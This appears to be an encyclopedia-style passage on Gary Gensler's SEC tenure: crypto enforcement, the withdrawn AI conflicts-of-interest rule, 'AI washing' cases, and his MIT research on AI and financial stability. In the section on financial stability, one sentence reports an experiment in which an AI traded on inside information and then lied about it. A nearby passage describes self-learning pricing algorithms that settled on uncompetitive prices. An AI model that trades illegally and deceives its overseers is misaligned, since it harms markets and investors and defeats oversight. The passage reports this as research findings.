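Peirce accepted that a company could sell tokens through an investment contract, but she denied that this made the token itself a security forever, any more than the Howey case had turned oranges into securities. She also thought that firms told to register had no practical way to do so. A stock exchange registered with the SEC could not simply list bitcoin alongside securities, and a network run by thousands of strangers had no management to sign its accounts. She proposed giving developers three years to build a network before the registration rules applied. Coinbase asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for crypto, but the agency refused, so companies had to work out their duties from lawsuits against other companies.

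Gensler replied that Congress had defined securities broadly so that the law would not need rewriting for each invention. He thought the industry had understood the SEC's message but disliked it. He also pointed out that the same crypto firm might run an exchange, hold customers' assets and trade against those customers, jobs that the stock market keeps separate. FTX, a large exchange with close ties to its founder's trading firm, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. The collapse is good evidence that combining those jobs is dangerous, but weaker evidence for the SEC's approach, because FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas and taking customers' money was illegal whether or not tokens were securities.

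The courts supported Gensler's reading of the law more than the way he applied it. Judges Failla and Rakoff both accepted that the Howey test could cover tokens trading on exchanges. But the appeals court in the Grayscale case found the SEC's reasoning inadequate, and in January 2025 another appeals court reached the same conclusion about the agency's refusal to write the rules Coinbase had asked for.

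The SEC dropped most of these cases after Gensler left, so they produced no appeals court ruling on when a token is a security. It abandoned its case against Coinbase in February 2025 and its cases against the exchanges Kraken and Binance that spring. In August the SEC and Ripple ended their appeals, which left Ripple's $125 million fine in place.

### An app that works for two people

Gensler had been interested in AI since his first months in office. In September 2021 he told an advisory committee that predictive data analytics (AI and similar tools that predict or steer investors' behavior) were behind many of the changes in how firms dealt with customers (Gensler, 2021). The SEC had just asked the public about trading apps' prompts and game-like features, and it received more than 2,300 comments. On 26 July 2023 the commission voted 3–2 to propose a rule on AI, according to JD Supra.

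Gensler explained his reasons for the proposed rule in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. As a child he was dressed in green and his identical twin in red, and he had grown tired of green. He asked whether an app that learned this and stopped showing him green buttons would be doing so to improve his decisions or to increase the firm's revenue.

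Suppose an app picks one of two funds for a customer with $10,000. Fund A should return 6% a year after costs and pays the app's owner 0.1%. Fund B should return 5.8% and pays the owner 0.5%. If the app ranks the funds only by the customer's return, it picks A. If it adds the owner's payment to that return, A scores 6.1 and B scores 6.3, so it picks B. The customer then loses $20 a year and may never notice, while the owner earns an extra $40. With a million such customers, the loss comes to $20 million a year.

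*Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), the SEC's proposed rule, describes a case against Charles Schwab, whose automated adviser charged no fee. The SEC alleged that Schwab had preset the share of customers' money that the service kept in cash to guarantee revenue for an affiliate, and had not told customers about the conflict. Schwab paid $187 million in 2022 to settle. The case supports Gensler's claim that software can put a firm's interest first, but it also shows that the SEC could punish this without a new rule.

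Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to serve their clients' interests. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires brokers to act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. This left a gap in existing law, because an app can get people to trade more with a flashing button or a notification without recommending anything. Gensler wanted to cover those interactions too.

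### What firms would have had to do

The proposed rule applied whenever a firm used a "covered technology" to deal with an investor. The SEC defined this as any calculation, algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" how investors behave or how their investments turn out. The definition would include a language model that drafted advertisements for a firm's services, and a spreadsheet that used past market returns to suggest how a customer should divide savings among stocks and bonds. It would exclude a web page that only showed an account balance and a chatbot that reset passwords.

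Under the proposal, a firm would first have to test the technology and look for conflicts. A conflict would exist if the technology took any interest of the firm into account, however slightly. The firm would then have to decide whether the conflict put its own interest ahead of the investor's, and many conflicts would not. For example, an app might tell customers to hold steady in a falling market, but only after they had withdrawn a certain amount of money. The timing would show that the firm had an interest in keeping their fees, yet the firm could reasonably conclude that the advice was good for them.

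If the firm's interest came first, the firm had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. In the two-fund example, the owner could eliminate the conflict by removing its own revenue from the calculation. Or it could try to neutralize the effect by counting the customer's return three times, so that A scored 18.1 and B scored 17.9. But if B returned 5.9% instead of 5.8%, B would score 18.2 and rank first again. A firm that chose this remedy would need to keep testing it, for instance by comparing the app's choices with and without the revenue figure.

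Telling customers about a conflict would not have satisfied the proposed rule. Under existing rules, disclosure was often enough for advisers if clients understood the conflict and agreed to it, although brokers also had to reduce some conflicts. The SEC argued that disclosure might fail with software that adapted to each customer, because a notice covering every possible conflict would be too long to use and a prompt could still influence customers who knew about it.

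### The abacus problem

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Peirce (2023) called this a loss of faith in the idea that "investors can think for themselves". She asked how a firm could be sure that it had found one biased factor among thousands. The SEC estimated that a firm with simple technology would need 25 hours of initial work and a firm with complex technology 350 hours. Peirce found these estimates hard to believe given everything the rule required. She expected small firms to give up useful tools.

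Mark Uyeda, the other Republican commissioner, thought the proposed rule might cover even an abacus. Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals*, said firms could spend countless hours documenting why a desktop calculator had no conflicts of interest. He also argued that the SEC had dealt with brokers' and advisers' conflicts in 2019 and should have limited the new rule to whatever those measures had missed.

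They were right about the definition, as the SEC's own spreadsheet example shows. PLANADVISER's *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* (2024) reports that William Birdthistle, who had led the division that helped draft the proposal, told Congress that its breadth worried him too. Uyeda's narrower rule would have addressed much of the criticism while keeping Gensler's main point about prompts that are not recommendations. The SEC had listed a version of that rule for brokers as an alternative in its proposal.

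Peirce's objection to abandoning disclosure is harder to settle. Disclosure works best when people can compare what they are told with what they are getting, and a customer who sees only Fund B cannot do that. But a ban on conflicts would also hurt customers if firms responded by withdrawing cheap automated advice, and the SEC acknowledged that some might.

The Fifth Circuit's decision in June 2024 also made a legal weakness in the proposal clearer. For investment advisers, the SEC had relied on the same section of the Dodd-Frank Act as in its private fund rules. After the decision, the part of the proposal covering investors in private funds would have been difficult to defend. The decision was less of a threat to the rule's protection of ordinary customers.

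The proposed AI rule addressed conflicts of interest, not systemic risk, although Gensler was warning about both. He discussed them separately in his 2024 speech *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, covering the proposal under conflicts of interest. The rule would have allowed every broker in the country to use the same AI model, as long as the model did not favor the broker.

### Withdrawal

In May 2024 Gensler said he had asked his staff to consider a modified proposal. He told a fund industry conference that the substance of the comment letters, not their number, had persuaded him, PLANADVISER reported. He still defended the rule's purpose. The SEC set a target of October 2024 for a new version (PLANADVISER, 2024), then moved the target to 2025, according to the IPA's *The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Looks Ahead to 2025* (2024). Gensler left the SEC before the new version appeared.

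His successors withdrew the proposal and 13 others on 12 June 2025 (Carlton Fields, *One Fell Swoop*, 2025). They gave no detailed reasons, according to Cooley (2025). In its notice, also titled *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said it would have to issue a new proposal to regulate the subject later. It had held a public discussion of AI that March. Peirce (2025) asked there whether firms needed guidance and how to keep that guidance current. SEC officials said such discussions would help them prepare any future rules, according to Free Writings (2025).

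### AI washing

Gensler had more success with cases that needed no new rule. He used the term "AI washing" for misleading investors about whether or how a firm uses AI. On 18 March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers accused of this (SEC, 2024).

Delphia, a Toronto firm, had said from 2019 to 2023 that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed. The SEC found that it did not have the technology it described, and Delphia paid $225,000. Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised expert forecasts driven by AI. The SEC also found that it had falsely claimed to offer a tax-saving service. Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Fines Two Firms for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims* (2024)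 reported that Global Predictions said it had clarified its marketing and was glad to put the matter behind it.

WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More "AI Washing" Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024) counted the cases against Delphia and Global Predictions as additions to earlier ones, though they are often called the first AI-washing cases. In August 2023 the SEC had sued Mina Tadrus, a fund manager who promised investors high returns from AI trading. The penalties against Delphia and Global Predictions were small, and false claims about software are no harder to prosecute than other false claims. But the cases fit Gensler's view that the old laws covered new technology. His successors agreed at least this far, and in April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had told investors AI was completing purchases when workers were doing it by hand.

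### Departure

At a bitcoin conference in July 2024, Donald Trump promised to fire Gensler on his first day as president. On 21 November, after Trump won the election, Gensler announced that he would resign. He left on Inauguration Day, 20 January 2025, with almost a year and a half of his term remaining. Uyeda took over as acting chair.

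## MIT and the argument that AI could cause a financial crisis, 2018–2026

Gensler began writing about AI and financial stability before he joined the SEC, while he was teaching at MIT from 2018 to early 2021. In 2020, he and a research assistant described how financial firms that relied on similar AI could all get into trouble together. In November 2026, back at MIT, he made a separate prediction that didn't depend on how financial firms used AI. He said investors and lenders had put too much money into AI and that a downturn would follow.

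### From blockchain to deep learning

Gensler came to MIT to teach at its business school and to advise the Media Lab, whose researchers were studying digital currencies. His first course was on blockchain, the shared electronic ledger behind bitcoin, and MIT put the lectures online for free. He later taught a course on financial technology that also covered AI, and he worked on the subject with MIT's computer science laboratory.

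His research assistant, Lily Bailey, came from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science and later followed him to the SEC. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gensler and Bailey looked at what might happen once most financial firms used deep learning, a form of AI that finds patterns in data with many-layered neural networks. A neural network is a large set of linked calculations. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers in them until the network's predictions fit past data. A network can have billions of these numbers, so even the people who built it often cannot explain why it approved one loan and refused another.

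Gensler and Bailey expected deep learning to make finance more efficient, help firms manage risk and bring loans and advice to more people. They thought the danger would come later, once the technology was widespread.

### How a shared model could make firms sell together

They described three conditions that let trouble spread through the financial system, which Universität Hamburg summarizes as monoculture, interconnectedness and regulatory gaps.

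A monoculture is a system whose members rely on the same data or models and so can fail together. It leads to herding, in which many firms make the same decision at the same time. Suppose ten funds each use a model with a 5% chance each day of producing a mistaken sell signal. If the models err independently, all ten funds will sell by mistake on the same day about once in 10 trillion days, but if the funds share one model, this will happen on one day in 20.

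One fund selling by mistake hardly moves the price, but ten selling at once may push it down far enough that other funds, which bought the same asset with borrowed money, also have to sell to repay their lenders. Each of the ten funds makes a false sale on 5% of days whether or not their mistakes coincide, so an inspector who examined them one at a time would see no difference.

Interconnectedness means that many firms depend on the same company, as European banks depended on AIG's promises in 2008. With AI, that company might be a supplier of data or models. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) gives an example from the paper, Intercontinental Exchange, which came to dominate American mortgage data by buying three other companies. Regulatory gaps arise because officials wrote the existing rules for older and simpler models.

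Gensler and Bailey then traced five ways deep learning could worsen these conditions. Vereckey describes the five ways for MIT Sloan in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*.

| Pathway | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Data | Firms train their models on the same few datasets and get similar predictions |
| Model design | Firms build models in similar ways, and the models may overreact to unusual events |
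| Regulation | Lightly regulated start-ups adopt AI faster than banks, and business moves to them |
| Algorithmic coordination | Models at different firms respond to one another and settle on the same strategy |
| User interfaces | Customers get similar advice from similar chatbots and make the same investments |

Before 2008, investors relied on three rating agencies to judge complicated bundles of debt, so when the agencies were wrong, almost everyone was wrong. Gensler and Bailey thought the small number of people able to build deep learning models might create a similar problem. Many of these people had trained together and would tend to make the same choices when designing models, which the two called the "apprentice effect".

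The newest data, from smartphones, wearable devices and car sensors, also did not go back far enough to cover a full financial cycle. A lender's model trained on them might therefore include no data from a recession.

Regulators could also make matters worse by insisting that every model be explainable, because firms might then all choose the few designs that passed, or rent their AI from the same few approved suppliers. Gensler and Bailey therefore wanted regulators to accept several ways of meeting a rule.

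Their other remedies for individual firms were to map which data each part of the business relied on, maintain models carefully and hold more capital. For the whole system, they suggested stress tests, reviews comparing many firms at once, a record of which outside suppliers firms depended on, extra buffers, and plans for intervening once a crisis had begun. But they wrote that even taken together, the measures were "insufficient to the task". Extra capital, for instance, would help a fund survive a fall in prices without having to sell, but it would not stop ten funds from acting on the same false signal.

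### A few base models and thousands of firms

In 2020, Gensler and Bailey wrote mostly about firms that trained their own models on shared data. ChatGPT and its rivals gave firms a reason to share the model as well. In July 2023, in his *“Isaac Newton to AI” Remarks before the National Press Club*, Gensler applied the argument to base models, the large AI models on which many companies build applications.

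Gensler expected the market for base models to end up with one or a few suppliers. Training a model takes huge amounts of data and computing power, which favors large companies. Each application built on the model can send back more data that the supplier uses to improve it, and a better model attracts more applications. Financial firms that built on the same model might make the same decisions because they were "getting the same signal".

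Banks already had guidance on checking their models for errors, and Gensler said regulators should update it. But he did not think that would be enough, because the checks were mainly microprudential, meant to keep each firm sound. He also wanted macroprudential measures, which are meant to keep the whole system stable.

In a February 2024 speech at Yale Law School, which the SEC published, Gensler pointed out that one search engine and three cloud companies already dominated their markets. All three cloud companies had ties to leading AI developers. Citing the film *Her*, in which a man learns that his virtual companion is talking to 8,316 other people, Gensler asked his audience to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on one base model or source of data.

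He gave few details of the macroprudential measures he had in mind, but he told Bloomberg in 2023 that AI could cause "the crisis of 2032 or 2028".

### Would the models really agree?

Angelo Calvello, a co-founder of an investment firm that uses deep learning, thinks firms' models will differ too much to form a monoculture. In Institutional Investor's *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, he argues that two managers who used the same type of network on the same problem would still get different results, because they would choose and prepare their data differently, set up their networks in different ways and retrain them at different times. Investors also have different goals, so a pension fund may buy the shares that a hedge fund is selling.

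Calvello adds that herding is much older than AI. Traditional computer-driven funds use similar data and a few formulas that are decades old. In the "quant quake" of August 2007, many of them lost money at the same time as they sold similar holdings. More than 1,000 institutions already use one risk management and trading platform, BlackRock's Aladdin. He thinks deep learning could reduce herding, because its models adapt and are less alike than the old formulas.

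Gensler acknowledged that herding was an old problem, but he thought AI would make it worse. Reg Compliance Watch's *‘Deep learning’ foreshadows risks, says Gensler* quotes him on herding in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in dot-com shares and in subprime mortgages.

Calvello's argument is strongest for firms like his own that build their models from scratch. It is weaker for a firm that rents a base model, because the supplier has already made most of the choices he lists. The quant quake is partial evidence against it, since the funds involved had built their own models and still sold at the same time.

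Some variety among firms helps, but perhaps less than he supposes. If each of the ten funds sharing one model independently ignored false signals half the time, all ten would sell together only about once in 20,000 days. But at least five would still sell together on about 3% of days, compared with once in 16,000 days if the funds used ten independent models. Five large funds may be enough to start a fall in prices.

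Calvello is more convincing when he says that Gensler and Bailey offered a hypothesis. They used that word themselves, and they did not measure how similar firms' models were or how often the models made the same mistake. Without those measurements, nobody can tell whether real funds are more like the ten that share one model or the ten with independent models.

Economists Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that AI could make the financial system more or less stable, depending on how severe a shock is, what goals firms give their AI and how firms respond to one another (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024). In a bank run, for example, each depositor has more reason to withdraw money when others do. AI that reacts within seconds might calm a small disturbance by buying when prices dip too far. In a severe disturbance, it might sell just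 as quickly, because the safest course would be to sell before everyone else. They therefore expect future crises to be more intense.

This weakens Gensler's case because shared models may do no harm for years, and may even make markets steadier. But it also strengthens his case, because firms could then run into trouble without any false signal. Each firm can be right to sell first, even if the combined selling is disastrous for all of them.

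Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) also share Gensler and Bailey's doubts about data. Financial crises are rare and each one is different, so a model has few examples to learn from. The goals that firms set are another problem. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, cites an experiment in which researchers told an AI to obey securities law and maximize profits. The AI traded on inside information and then lied about it.

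### Early evidence

Researchers have begun to test these ideas, mostly in simulated markets. At a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference in May 2026, the venture capitalist and MIT research fellow Paul Kedrosky described a simulation in which some traders were AI programs that monitored the whole market and adapted to it. According to the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), he found that once these programs made up about 6% of the market, or even less, trading quickly became synchronized and the market had repeated crises.

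If real markets behave this way, herding could begin long before AI dominates trading. But Kedrosky called the work "purely experimental", and the 6% figure depends on how he designed his traders. They could all see the same things and respond at once, which makes synchronization more likely. Real funds differ in what they may buy, how much they borrow and how fast they trade.

In another simulation, Kedrosky gave language models lightly disguised versions of seven financial turning points, from the Great Depression to the years since 2022. The models tended to underreact to the serious crises and overreact to minor trouble. He blamed their training data, because people also predict badly at turning points. This supports the idea that models can share a blind spot, though it suggests a danger other than mass selling. Firms that all trusted such models, much as investors had trusted the rating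 agencies, might not notice a crisis until it was well under way.

Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, presented evidence on algorithmic coordination at the same conference. When he and his colleagues let self-learning algorithms set prices for an asset, the algorithms tended to settle on less competitive prices than they should have, without being programmed to. The researchers also found the algorithms' behavior hard to predict or explain, which supports Gensler and Bailey's concern that regulators would struggle to spot coordination. However, the experiments show that customers might pay too much and offer little evidence about whether markets would crash.

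Foucault also described how AI might leave markets with fewer independent opinions. Fast traders can use it to infer what other investors know from those investors' trades. The investors who did the original research then earn less from it, so they may do less of it. He and two co-authors found that stock analysts' short-term earnings forecasts had improved over the years, while their forecasts for two or more years ahead had worsened. They linked the change to new kinds of data, which are mostly useful for predicting the near future.

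None of this work measures how often real firms' AI models make the same trade at the same time. Regulators would need to know which models and data each firm uses. Gensler and Bailey proposed collecting that information in 2020.

### Return to MIT

Gensler returned to MIT in January 2025, within days of leaving the SEC, to teach and to work again with the computer science laboratory on finance and AI. He also started a podcast, *Power and Consequences*, with Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize.

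One of their guests was Peter Fisher, who had gone with Gensler to inspect Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. Gensler said that American growth might be weaker over the next five to ten years and that share prices did not yet reflect this, according to MIT Sloan. Fisher worried that investors were pouring money into AI and other industries that President Trump favored, leaving less for the rest of the economy.

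In Bloomberg's 2026 podcast *Former SEC Chair Gary Gensler Talks SpaceX & Mega IPO Risks*, Gensler again warned that AI models could endanger financial stability. That autumn, though, his forecast about the money going into AI attracted more attention.

### "Already a bubble"

In an interview CNN published on 16 November 2026, Gensler called AI "already a bubble". He argued that investors pay for a new technology's infrastructure before it earns much revenue, as they did with electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. Eventually, he said, growth levels off and investment shrinks (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*). He said the only question was whether this would bring "a soft recession or something more dramatic", and he expected it to start before the presidential election of November 2028.

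He worried about the scale of the spending, which some estimates put at $800 billion a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (2026). 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判* (2026), a Chinese news agency's account of the interview, adds that he thought lenders had lent too much too quickly. He said large technology companies were spending five times as much as three years earlier, and that circular financing and off-balance-sheet deals were hiding how much lenders stood to lose.

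In circular financing, a supplier helps its customers pay for its products. A chipmaker might invest $1 billion in an AI developer that then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker can report $1 billion in sales that it funded itself.

Gensler thought the large technology companies would probably survive. He expected bankruptcies among the smaller cloud companies that borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them to AI developers. For example, a company that borrowed $8 billion at 10% would owe $800 million a year in interest. If it collected $2 billion a year in rent, it would have $1.2 billion left to run its business and repay the loan. If rents fell by half, it would have only $200 million.

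Gensler predicted a downturn like the one after the dot-com crash, and milder than the one in 2008. Shareholders bore most of the losses in the dot-com crash, but in 2008 much of the loss fell on banks that had borrowed heavily, and they cut their lending to everyone else. His forecast therefore depends on banks not having lent too much to AI companies, which is hard to check if he is right that some of the lending is hidden. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a report on Vanderbilt University's website, warns that a correction could look more like 2008 because the economy relies so heavily on AI investment and the financing is so opaque.

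Gensler gave the interview while AI shares were falling. Investors around the world had sold them after Democrats, helped by voters' hostility to data centers, won control of Congress on 3 November. The market strategist Ed Yardeni thought the sellers were overreacting and called the backlash against AI "a speed bump, not a roadblock" (Yardeni, 2026, *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL*).

Yardeni calls the bubble self-correcting, because fear of high prices keeps them from rising too far. According to 财联社, he notes that chipmakers' shares cost less relative to their profits than the average share, whereas technology shares in 1999 were extremely expensive. He also thinks bond investors are already doing the job Gensler believes lenders have neglected. In *US MARKET CALL*, Yardeni (2026) points out that bond investors have been charging more to lend to riskier companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which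 rents out AI computing power.

Both observations are less reassuring than they seem. Chipmakers' profits come largely from the spending that Gensler expects to fall, so their shares could look cheap just before those profits disappear. Higher interest rates may discourage new borrowing, but they also make it harder for indebted companies to refinance, which could cause the bankruptcies he predicts.

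The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 11.6% between 6 October and 20 November, then rose 7.1% by 1 December. Yardeni (2026), in *Tug-of-War*, took the rebound as support for his view that the economy had not justified such a steep fall. The index was still about 5% below its October record, and Gensler's forecast covers almost two more years.
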